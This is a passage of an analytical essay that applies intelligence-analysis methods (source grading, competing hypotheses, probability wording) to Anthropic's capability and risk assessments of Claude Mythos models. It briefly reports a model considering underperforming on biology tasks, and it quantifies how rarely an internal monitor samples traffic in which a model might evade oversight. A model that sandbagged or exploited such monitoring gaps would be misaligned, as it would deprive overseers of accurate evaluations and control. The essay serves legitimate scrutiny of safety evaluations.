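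A grader also has to find out where an outside assessor got its information. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on scores, questionnaire answers and an interview that Anthropic supplied, along with background knowledge of earlier models. Anthropic could also edit the summary. If a grader counted that assessment as independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, the grader would be counting the same information twice, which intelligence analysts call circular reporting.

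### How well the code works

The code has a poor record in tests. In *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968), Baker, McKendry and Mace examined ratings from US Army field exercises and found that most were matched pairs such as B2 or C3. Some matching is natural because good sources tend to supply good information, but this much suggests that raters made one judgement and recorded it twice. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975), Samet asked army officers to translate the ratings into probabilities. The officers disagreed widely about what the same rating meant, and the number influenced them more than the letter.

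Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy*, ran two experiments with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. The analysts saw pairs of letter and number ratings and estimated the probability that the information was accurate. The more the letter and number conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with each other, and the less consistent each was when the same pair came up again. Such conflicts are the reason for having two scales. A reader who sees C5 beside the published survey result may know that something is wrong, but readers will disagree about how much to believe the result.

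*Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) argues that such scales hide subjective judgement instead of guiding it. Irwin and Mandel recommend giving a numeric probability that the information is accurate, having collectors work with analysts, and revising the estimate as new information arrives. They would also replace the fixed scales with guidance suited to the context, because a source may be reliable on one subject and not on another. Mandel led a NATO research group, SAS-114, whose final report (2020) includes a similar critique by him and Irwin. Their advice to use numeric probabilities matches METR's suggestion that staff should be free to answer with any percentage.

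The probability that a survey is accurate doesn't show how much its result bears on the capability question, but Bayes' rule can. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor starts with a 20% estimate that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher. She thinks a unanimous "no" would be 90% likely if it couldn't, and still 60% likely if it could, because the wording and follow-ups favoured that answer. The result then lowers her estimate to 14% (0.12 / 0.84). If a neutral survey would produce a unanimous "no" only 20% of the time when the model could replace a junior researcher, the same result would lower her estimate to about 5% (0.04 / 0.76). Another assessor might choose different inputs, but the two could then see where they disagreed.

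### Reporting enough to grade

Nobody can grade evidence that a company describes too briefly. To address this, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts. It covers how a test relates to a threat, how its designers built and scored it, how hard testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what it was compared with, and how the company interpreted the results. As part of that interpretation, companies are also asked to report which results would have changed their conclusion and any notable disagreement among staff.

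Under those headings, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 does well on comparisons but worse on interpretation, because it doesn't explain how Anthropic weighed the mixed results. The biology section of the February 2026 report discloses a different limitation. Anthropic hadn't repeated its uplift trial or its expert testing for Opus 4.6, so it put Opus 4's results in the newer model's column and labelled them as such. Readers can therefore see that two of the most informative results are not direct evidence about Opus 4.6.

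A company could satisfy STREAM by reporting every detail of a weak test, but a source grader would still mark the test down. STREAM wasn't written for staff surveys, though its approach is easy to apply to them. In its February report, Anthropic said how many people responded, how it chose them and roughly what it asked. It left out the answer options, the survey's title and the heading above the key question. METR learned these only because Anthropic shared the questionnaire. Printing it would have taken about a page and let any reader see that "unlikely" meant anything up to 50%.

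## Claude Mythos 5 and the novel-weapons threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5, could not stand in for a world-leading specialist in designing a new chemical or biological weapon, but considered this much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic had far more evidence this time than a staff survey, though most of it fitted several explanations equally well. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a method for that situation.

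### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two forms of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. Nobody can test the whole path to a new weapon without developing one, so Anthropic relied on substitutes for that test.

The most striking result came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an invented crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Each team had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that producing such plans without AI would have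 taken 40 to 95 working days.

In an uplift trial, five teams of three drew up scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemical trial, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but a comparison group of three is too small to show much about the size of the effect.

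Specialists also red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to get dangerous help from it. They described the model as the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. They also found that it tended to choose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes. A panel from Deloitte noticed that it often detected a flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway.

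Finally, Anthropic ran two automated tests with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, on unpublished data that the model could not have seen in training. In one, the model had to predict from a few measurements which genetic sequences would perform best, then design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market. On average, Mythos 5 beat 90% of them at prediction and 75% at design. The other test, about harmless viruses used in gene therapy, had no human comparison group.

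Anthropic gave two main reasons for its conclusion. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and its strategic judgement was poor. It tended to accept the user's framing and to miss how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic also gave less weight to the benchmark results because AI models often do worse in real work than in tests.

Yet Anthropic placed the model "near the border" of the threshold. It thought Mythos 5 might already replace world-class experts in a few areas, and that the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. This closely resembles the phrase "significantly help threat actors", which Anthropic had dropped from the threshold a month earlier, in May. The old text also required greater damage, so Mythos 5 wouldn't automatically have met it. But the revision may well have determined whether the model met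 the threshold, and Anthropic didn't publish a judgement under the earlier wording.

### Stronger protections, with one exception

Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers that sent almost every biology question to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), developing more precise classifiers first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An August update cut diverted requests by about 85%, though Fable 5 still wouldn't help with professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else.

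Anthropic added extra classifiers but kept its existing security controls against theft. It acknowledged that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. If Anthropic had found that the model crossed the threshold, its recommendation of much stronger security for the whole industry would have applied, so the determination still mattered even though Anthropic called the classifiers a precaution. Anthropic rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

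Anthropic also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was below the threshold, and it kept the same biological safeguards. In November it judged Mythos 5.2 to be below the threshold too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar division, with strong biology safeguards on Fable and a verification programme for researchers who want to use Mythos.

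Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the November exercises. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports teams wrote with Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. The 15 days can't be compared with the 40 to 95 days from June because the tasks were different.

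Mowshowitz agreed with the determination but doubted the method. In his view, Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel. He wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. He also expects someone to eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and he isn't convinced that such tests would detect this in advance.

His worry applies closely to Anthropic's reasoning. If the conclusion depends on the model's weak originality and poor judgement, a new way of prompting it or connecting it to tools could overturn that conclusion even if the model itself hasn't changed. Pre-release tests can't cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. Frequent retesting would catch the change sooner. Fable's classifiers would limit the damage in the meantime, but not if a state had already stolen the weights.

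### One missing step or the whole chain

Critics can object more broadly that conclusions of this kind require much less evidence in one direction than in the other. A company needs evidence about nearly the whole chain from design to deployment to find that a model has crossed the threshold, but only one missing or uncertain step to find that it hasn't. Since nobody can ethically test the whole chain, some step will always be uncertain, and a company acting in good faith will keep concluding "not crossed".

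Part of this asymmetry reflects ordinary probability rather than bias, because uncertainty compounds over several steps, as in the layered judgements of the Iraq estimate. An assessor who is 90% sure that a model can handle each of five independent steps should be only 59% sure that it can handle all five (0.9⁵).

She biases her estimate when she treats a failed test as proof that a step is missing. Suppose the model fails at one step, but she sees a 30% chance that the testers prompted it badly or that a real team could work around the problem. The chance of a crossing then drops from 59% to about 20% (0.3 × 0.9⁴). If her company calls a crossing "ruled out" only at 5% or below, she still hasn't ruled it out.

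The best defence of Anthropic is that the weaknesses it focused on are relevant to its threshold. The threshold concerns replacing a rare specialist, and originality and judgement are much of what such a person contributes. If the model does lack them, its skill at other steps doesn't make up for that. Anthropic also acted despite having only partial evidence.

That reply works only if the weaknesses are real. When the evidence for them is unclear, the default classification matters. For known weapons, Anthropic would classify Mythos 5 as over the threshold unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, partly because it had been unable to rule this out for earlier models. It applied no such default to novel weapons. Under this approach, the first crossing of any threshold will be the hardest to declare, because no earlier model has shifted the burden of proof. But if the company presumed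 that models were over every threshold until shown otherwise, the lack of an end-to-end test would soon put every strong model over all of them. Proposed solutions include adding intermediate warning levels and examining more carefully whether an apparent weakness is real.

### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, set out ACH in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He thought analysts too often settled on the explanation that seemed most likely and then looked for evidence to support it, without noticing that the same evidence also supported other explanations. His method, slightly condensed, is as follows.

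1. List the hypotheses, preferably with people who hold different views, and include some that seem unlikely.
2. List the evidence, along with important assumptions and anything that ought to have turned up but didn't.
3. Put the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Weigh diagnosticity, which is how well a piece of evidence separates the hypotheses. A fever shows a doctor that a patient is ill, but it has little diagnostic value if every likely illness causes one.
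5. Try to reject hypotheses. The strongest is the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most in its favour.
6. Test sensitivity by asking how the conclusion would change if a crucial piece of evidence were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, and name future observations that would change the view.

Applied to Mythos 5, the ability in question is to replace a world-leading specialist across a whole project. Four hypotheses are worth comparing:

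- **Absent:** the model can't replace such a specialist at any important step.
- **Poorly elicited:** it could do so throughout, but the testers failed to bring this out.
- **Some steps only:** it can do so at certain steps and not at others.
- **Tests can't tell:** the results would have looked much the same whether or not the model had the ability.

The matrix below is an illustration. Anthropic didn't publish one, and another assessor could defend different marks. C means consistent and I means inconsistent.

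| Evidence | Absent | Poorly elicited | Some steps only | Tests can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team | I | C | C | C |
| Red-teamers got help they would have sought from a specialist consultant | C | C | C | C |
| The model beat most skilled people on the sequence task | C | C | C | C |
| It rarely produced new ideas | C | C | C | C |
| All five catastrophe plans had critical gaps, though each team had a skilled model user | C | I | C | C |
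| Nobody tested the model's designs in a laboratory | C | C | C | C |

Four of the six rows don't help distinguish between the hypotheses. An ordinary consultant isn't one of the world's few leading experts, so the consultant row is less alarming than it looks. The sequence task measured a narrow skill that a model could have without being able to run a project.

The model's lack of new ideas, one of Anthropic's two main reasons, doesn't show whether the ability was absent or poorly elicited. The chemistry testers said the model had trouble going beyond published work "without specialized prompting", which suggests that better prompting helped. On the sequence task, the model improved on most measures when it had more time and could study eight earlier attempts. Anthropic also noticed that the version used in the human trials considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology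 tasks, but Anthropic didn't think this affected its conclusions.

The crop exercise counts against "absent", and a rough calculation can illustrate how strongly. If all six teams had been equally good and finished in random order, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). If specialists had kept a clear advantage, the chance might have been one in twenty (an invented figure). On those figures, the result would be four times as likely if the model erased the specialists' lead as if it didn't. An assessor who initially put the probability that it erased the lead at 50% would raise it to 80%. However, every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't show how large the specialists' lead would have been without it.

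The gaps in the catastrophe plans count against "poorly elicited", because a skilled user on each team should have brought out much of what the model could do. This row is also fragile, because a well-funded group working for months with tools it built itself might get more out of the model than a capable user could in a few days.

Heuer's rule favors "some steps only", which has no marks against it, while "absent" and "poorly elicited" have one each. This result matches Anthropic's view that the model might replace top experts in a few areas. But if an assessor discards the crop exercise, "absent" ties with it, and if she discards the catastrophe plans instead, "poorly elicited" does. The conclusion therefore depends on six teams of two and five teams of three. The November exercises add a little doubt about the crop result, since a team of specialists in the subject wrote the highest-rated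 report there.

The hypothesis "Tests can't tell" also has no marks against it, because it is compatible with almost any result. This is a weakness in the method, since an assessor who only counted marks would rank it joint first however good the tests were. It also isn't a proper rival to the other hypotheses, because it describes the tests and not the model. The only way to reject it is to check the tests themselves, for instance by having a laboratory carry out the plans from a harmless exercise to see whether the highest-scoring ones work.

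The last step of ACH would answer Mowshowitz's question about what counts as a crossing. Anthropic could announce that it would move towards "poorly elicited" if teams with three months to build tools produced plans without critical gaps, or towards "absent" if specialists regained a clear lead in a larger exercise that included teams without the model. It would still have to decide whether replacing an expert at some steps counts as a crossing, because the threshold's wording is unclear on that point.

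### What experiments on the method found

Controlled tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have had mostly disappointing results. In an early one, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner, Adelman and colleagues gave 24 professionals a complicated case to solve, with or without ACH. Half of them had experience in intelligence analysis. ACH significantly reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) only among those without that experience. The bias showed up mainly in how much weight people gave to the evidence, which simple marks of consistency don't control.

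Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (ACH), randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or to work without it. The analysts worked on a problem with a correct probabilistic answer and wrote down their reasoning. Those trained in ACH didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there were signs that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

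In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), analysts used statistics about four tribes to estimate the probability that a person belonged to each one. The ACH group was better at recognising which information was useful, but the group without a method gave slightly more accurate probabilities. This study and the one by Dhami and colleagues appear to draw on the same analysts, so they should not count as two independent failures.

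In *Coherence of Probability Judgments from Uncertain Evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) had 227 participants judge two hypotheses in each of six cases, using less tidy evidence from sources of varying reliability. ACH did not make participants' probabilities more coherent, meaning more logically consistent with one another. People who used it also tended to give weight to evidence because it suited one hypothesis, without properly considering how well it suited the other. Working across the rows is meant to prevent that mistake.

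In a 2019 experiment, Whitesmith similarly found that ACH had no statistically significant benefit in reducing confirmation bias or the tendency to let the order of the evidence affect its weight.

The matrix suggests two ways ACH could make judgements worse. First, an analyst might mark a result as consistent with two hypotheses when it is 90% likely under one and 30% likely under the other, although it should triple the odds in favour of the first. Second, an analyst might count related evidence twice. If the gaps in the catastrophe plans arose because the model had few good ideas, the two rows describe one weakness, and an analyst who counts them separately will be overconfident.

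### The case for ACH, and what worked better

Defenders of ACH have some good replies. Heuer warned that the matrix shouldn't dictate the conclusion, so a test that treats it as a calculator misses part of its purpose. Analysts who skip steps aren't really testing the method. Most importantly, these experiments generally supplied the hypotheses. In real cases, the worst failures often come from never considering the right one. The analysts who assessed Iraq's weapons barely considered that its programmes might be dormant, and a puzzle with a fixed list of answers can't show whether ACH would have led them to do so.

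These replies explain the disappointing results better than they show that ACH works. If trained analysts skip steps in an experiment, assessors at an AI company facing a release date probably will too. The strongest remaining argument for ACH, as for ICD 203, is that it makes an assessment easier to audit. An outsider can dispute one mark in the Mythos 5 matrix and see whether the conclusion changes, which is hard to do with several pages of prose. But a neat table could also give readers more confidence than the evidence deserves.

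Two simple statistical corrections did much better. In the 2018 study, Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the analysts' answers. Together, these corrections reduced the average error by 61%. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) found a similar pattern in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*. Adjusting and averaging produced large gains in accuracy. Neither ACH nor a method that led people through Bayes' rule improved accuracy, and ACH made people's probabilities less coherent.

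The adjustment is simple. Suppose an assessor gives "absent" 30%, "poorly elicited" 40% and "some steps only" 60%, and these are the only possibilities. Her figures add up to 130%. One common method finds the closest set of numbers that adds up to 100%, which here means subtracting 10 points from each to get 20%, 30% and 50%. "Tests can't tell" doesn't need its own probability, because uninformative tests should leave her figures close to what they were before she saw the results.

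Averaging helps because some assessors guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel out. Anthropic could ask ten people to record their probabilities separately before any discussion, then publish the average and the range alongside the matrix. Nobody has tested this on a capability threshold, where the correct answer may never be known. Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all ten assessors relied on the same five catastrophe plans and overestimated the skill of the people who prompted the model, their average would be wrong in the same direction.

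## The word "low" in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Assessors can only average probabilities written as numbers, and Anthropic publishes most of its conclusions about risk in words. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it rated the risk "low" for all four threats it assessed: misalignment (roughly, a model acting in ways its developers would find clearly objectionable), automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. These labels are Anthropic's conclusions, so a reader who wants to check them has to know what they mean. A security blogger at ai.rud.is is less interested in them, calling such labels the least interesting content in the report's 186 pages and recommending the accounts of specific incidents instead (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

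### How the words add up

Anthropic's argument about misalignment is the most formal of the four. It defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour after safeguards. For each kind of misalignment, the formula multiplies the probability that it exists by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that would get past the safeguards, then adds up the results. Each term could be given a number, but Anthropic describes them in words.

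| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would the harm be prevented or limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, in examples Anthropic has seen | "Low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown and severe, across many situations | "Very unlikely" | Not rated separately | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Not rated separately | "Low" | "Likely" |
| Deliberately engineered by someone | Not rated separately | "Low" overall risk | Not rated separately |

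Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported an overall risk rating of "very low", but chose "low" out of caution. Mowshowitz points out that the overall rating could not have been "very low", because Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, provided that "low" means the same thing in both ratings.

Anthropic defines its terms for misalignment at length, but Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and calls the overall verdict "kind of vibey". The ratings do not appear to correspond to a numerical scale. On the impact of automated research, Anthropic writes that its staff "do not have consensus on a specific likelihood".

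Earlier assessments were no more exact. In 2025, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), this meant that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe, but "significant" is also vague. Anthropic used "very low but not negligible" again for Opus 4.6. In its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Because the label was still "very low", readers couldn't tell whether the risk had risen by a tenth or tenfold.

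The labels also make it hard to tell whether people disagree. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium", yet he thinks catastrophic harm in the near term is "clearly still unlikely". He and Anthropic might have very different probabilities in mind, or they might be using different words for the same probability.

Verbal ratings are also hard to prove wrong. Anthropic discovered that for eleven months its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on traffic from contractors who rate its models' answers, about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic then retroactively changed an earlier rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was right to correct the rating, but if the ratings had been numbers, outsiders could also have seen how much difference it thought the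 gap had made.

OpenAI's early statements about Astra and Google's biological threshold don't include probabilities either. Outside reviewers use similar language. METR, for example, called it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold for automated research.

### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies assessed whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Moscow. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". The CIA's Board of National Estimates had agreed to the wording. Sherman Kent, a member of the Board, describes what happened next in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

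A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, although they had all approved the same sentence. This range disturbed Kent more than the official's misreading did. The estimate was the office's twenty-ninth, and he wondered whether the board had spent five months only seeming to agree.

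No attack came, but that doesn't show Kent was wrong, because odds of 65% leave about a one in three chance of no attack.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They first chose eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided the distinctions were finer than the evidence justified. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6
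- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

Kent's scale has a gap between 12% and 20%, so an analyst who thought something 15% likely had no term for it. Kent also gave two different figures for "unlikely", listing it as a synonym for "probably not" but telling readers that it meant about one chance in four.

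Kent wanted analysts to keep "possible" for important events to which they could attach no odds at all, and never to write "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility". A company could use "cannot rule out" in the same way, if it said that it had no estimate. Kent warned that readers would stop paying attention to the word if analysts used it for possibilities of little consequence. The same would happen if a company wrote "cannot rule out" about every new model.

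Many colleagues ignored the scheme or laughed at it. Kent called his more serious opponents "poets". One of them accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". The poets liked phrases such as "may well" because they suggest odds without stating any. They also argued that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the analyst expresses it. Kent admitted this and gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

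### Three unlikely things

US intelligence agencies now have a standard scale for probability terms, set out in the 2015 version of ICD 203. It has seven bands, each with one term from each of two sets, and analysts are discouraged from mixing the sets. The last column of the table, which isn't part of the directive, gives the probability that three independent events all happen if the probability of each falls in the band.

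| Term | Alternative term | Probability | All three of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | 0.0001–0.01% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | 0.01–0.8% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | 0.8–9.1% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | 9.1–17% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | 17–51% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | 51–86% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | 86–97% |

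The scale covers only likelihood, so it can't define "low risk", which in Anthropic's usage combines likelihood with the size of the harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is 1,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance of the same harm is one. People could reasonably call either risk "very low". A numeric version of Anthropic's rating would need a probability, a definition of the harm and a time period.

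Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and a company calls each failure "unlikely". If each failure has a 20% chance, the low end of the band, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. At the high end, 45%, it is 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45, or 9.1%, more than eleven times as high. If the company applies extra precautions when the chance of catastrophe reaches 5%, a reader who assumes the high end will expect them and a reader who assumes the low end won't.

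This multiplication assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the others more likely. Anthropic's claims aren't independent. Its first claim is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning an ability to evade oversight deliberately. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic admits many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

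An invented example shows how much that matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has such abilities. If it does, each of the three safeguards has an 80% chance of failing, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each safeguard then has a 26% chance of failing overall (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), which is "unlikely". Someone who assumes independence cubes 26% and gets 1.8%. The true chance that all three fail is 5.8% (0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.2³), mostly from cases where the model can evade oversight.

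Multiplying is also wrong when several claims are estimates of the same thing. Anthropic calls unknown, severe and widespread misalignment "very unlikely" on the basis of four sub-claims. In two of them it judges such misalignment "unlikely", and in the other two it judges this or a closely related kind "somewhat unlikely", a term that is in neither Kent's list nor the directive. Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability of such misalignment, and any one of four lines of evidence would lower it to 30%. If the four are independent, together they lower it to about 3%. If all four depend on the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed bad behaviour, the other three may add little to the first, and her estimate should stay close to 30%.

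"Likely" weakens even faster when a conclusion depends on several steps. Anthropic argues that it would probably prevent most harm from known or situation-specific misalignment inside the company. Its argument has four steps: a misaligned model would try more than once, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, Anthropic would notice at least one, and it would then stop the harm. If each step is "likely" in the directive's sense, given the steps before it, the chance that all four hold is between 9% and 41%. For the conclusion to be "likely", the steps must average at least 86%, which the directive calls "very likely".

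Anthropic could give at least one of those links a number. ai.rud.is reports that one of Anthropic's monitors reads only 0.2% of the category of internal traffic in which recent cybersecurity incidents occurred. If the monitor samples at random and no other monitor covers that traffic, it has an 18% chance of reading at least one of 100 separate attempts by a model. At 1,000 attempts the chance is 86%. In another category, where the monitor reads 25% of traffic, the chance is 94% after ten attempts. The monitor could still read an attempt without recognising it, and Mowshowitz notes that in two cases a later filter discarded most of the genuine problems. Whether "likely" is the right word therefore depends on where a model acts and how often, and an outsider could argue about both.

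### Words, numbers and accuracy

Publishing a probability scale helps readers less than putting the range beside each term. *Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) asked 924 people to interpret sentences containing the terms from ICD 203. Without any guide, their interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. When the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", they matched 66% of the time. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made no substantial difference. Some of Kent's supporters wanted to print his chart inside the back cover of every estimate, but this evidence suggests few readers would have benefited. Anthropic would do better to put the range beside each claim.

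Dhami and Mandel (2021) go further in *Words or Numbers?*, a review of research on how people communicate probability. They found that almost every intelligence organisation had responded to the Iraq failure by adopting a standard vocabulary instead of numbers. They accept that numbers are harder to get from experts and that readers with weak numeracy may misunderstand them. But they argue that training can reduce those problems, whereas ambiguity is inherent in using words. Mandel has long advocated numeric probabilities, so independent evidence is useful, and other researchers have tested the idea on a very large set of forecasts.

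In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analyzed 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They replaced each probability with the middle of a wider band, including the bands intelligence agencies use, and measured the loss of accuracy with scoring rules such as the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

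Rounding consistently made the forecasts worse, and the most skilled forecasters lost the most accuracy. For example, if events happen 22% of the time, a forecaster who says 22% will score 0.172 on average. If an editor changes this to "unlikely" and a reader takes the middle of that band, 32.5%, the average score worsens to 0.183. The loss on one forecast is small, but it brings no benefit.

Professional analysts can also produce usable numbers. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and their calibration was very good. Their main fault was underconfidence, as events they called probable happened more often than their figures implied. They were more underconfident in difficult forecasts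 and in those that mattered more to policy.

None of these forecasts was about AI capabilities, and most were about events whose outcomes were soon known. Tournament forecasters also get frequent feedback, while Anthropic's staff get almost none about catastrophes, so they might be much worse at judging whether a risk is 0.1% or 1%. The studies most strongly support using numbers for claims about the near future that someone can check.

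### Objections to numbers

A company can avoid the bogus precision that worried Kent's poets by publishing a range as wide as its uncertainty. A figure such as 3.7% for the risk of catastrophe would deserve their criticism. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. If Anthropic replaced "low" with "between 0.1% and 5%", readers would see how little it knows instead of imagining that it knows more. If staff can't agree even on a range, the company can publish their separate estimates.

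Others object that probability makes no sense for an event that can happen only once, such as the first catastrophe caused by an AI model. This objection persuades people who think of probability as a frequency. On the other common view, a probability expresses how strongly the evidence supports a claim, so a person can be 30% confident that a single event will happen. Anthropic has in effect accepted this second view by calling such events "unlikely". An assessor's calibration is also measured across many forecasts, so no single event has to repeat.

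Companies may worry more about headlines than about philosophical objections to giving a number. "Anthropic puts risk of catastrophe at 2%" would spread more widely than "low", and few people would read the definition of catastrophe or notice the period covered. But using words instead of numbers offers limited protection, as Fortune's misreading of OpenAI's announcement about ChatGPT agent showed. A company can make a number harder to quote out of context by stating the event, the period and the range in the same sentence.

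Legal exposure is a more practical obstacle. If a company published a 2% estimate and released the model, and someone then used it to cause a disaster, the victims' lawyers could present the number as proof that the company knew of the danger. Executives might respond by stating a lower number than they believe, which would be worse than an honest "low". Vague wording carries some legal risk too, since a court might find that "very low" misled people if internal messages showed much higher estimates. As a compromise, assessors could give their numbers in confidence to an outside reviewer, to be published after a fixed delay. That would protect the company from headlines during a release, though a court could still order it to disclose the numbers.

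### Which forecasts could be scored

Cotra writes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can "cleanly verified or falsified" as true or false. They could make some. A scorable forecast needs a definite event, a deadline and someone other than the forecaster to decide what happened. Before its next evaluation, Anthropic could publish forecasts such as these, in which the probabilities are invented:

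- There is a 40% chance that one of its models will score at least 85% on CoBench, its test of research ability, by the end of June 2027.
- There is a 25% chance that a repeat of the crop-disease exercise, with three times as many teams, will again put generalists ahead of specialists.
- There is a 10% chance that an outside reviewer with full access will reject the company's next determination.

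A forecast that Anthropic will declare a threshold crossed is easy to score but also easy to manipulate, because Anthropic decides the outcome. A company could earn an excellent score by forecasting that it won't declare a crossing and then never declaring one. The third forecast avoids this problem only if the reviewer is independent.

Scores would be informative only after many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated assessor gave 20 separate forecasts a 30% probability, about six would come true on average, but anything from two to ten would be unsurprising. A company that releases a few major models a year can't build a useful record from one determination per model. It would need dozens of smaller forecasts about test scores, trials and newly discovered weaknesses, ideally each linked to an individual by name or number so that the company could learn whose judgement to trust.

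Some claims, such as that a model "significantly helps" beginners, can be scored only after the company defines its terms. If the invented company Harrow instead forecasts that a trial with 500 beginners will find a rise of at least 15 percentage points, the trial will show whether the forecast was right.

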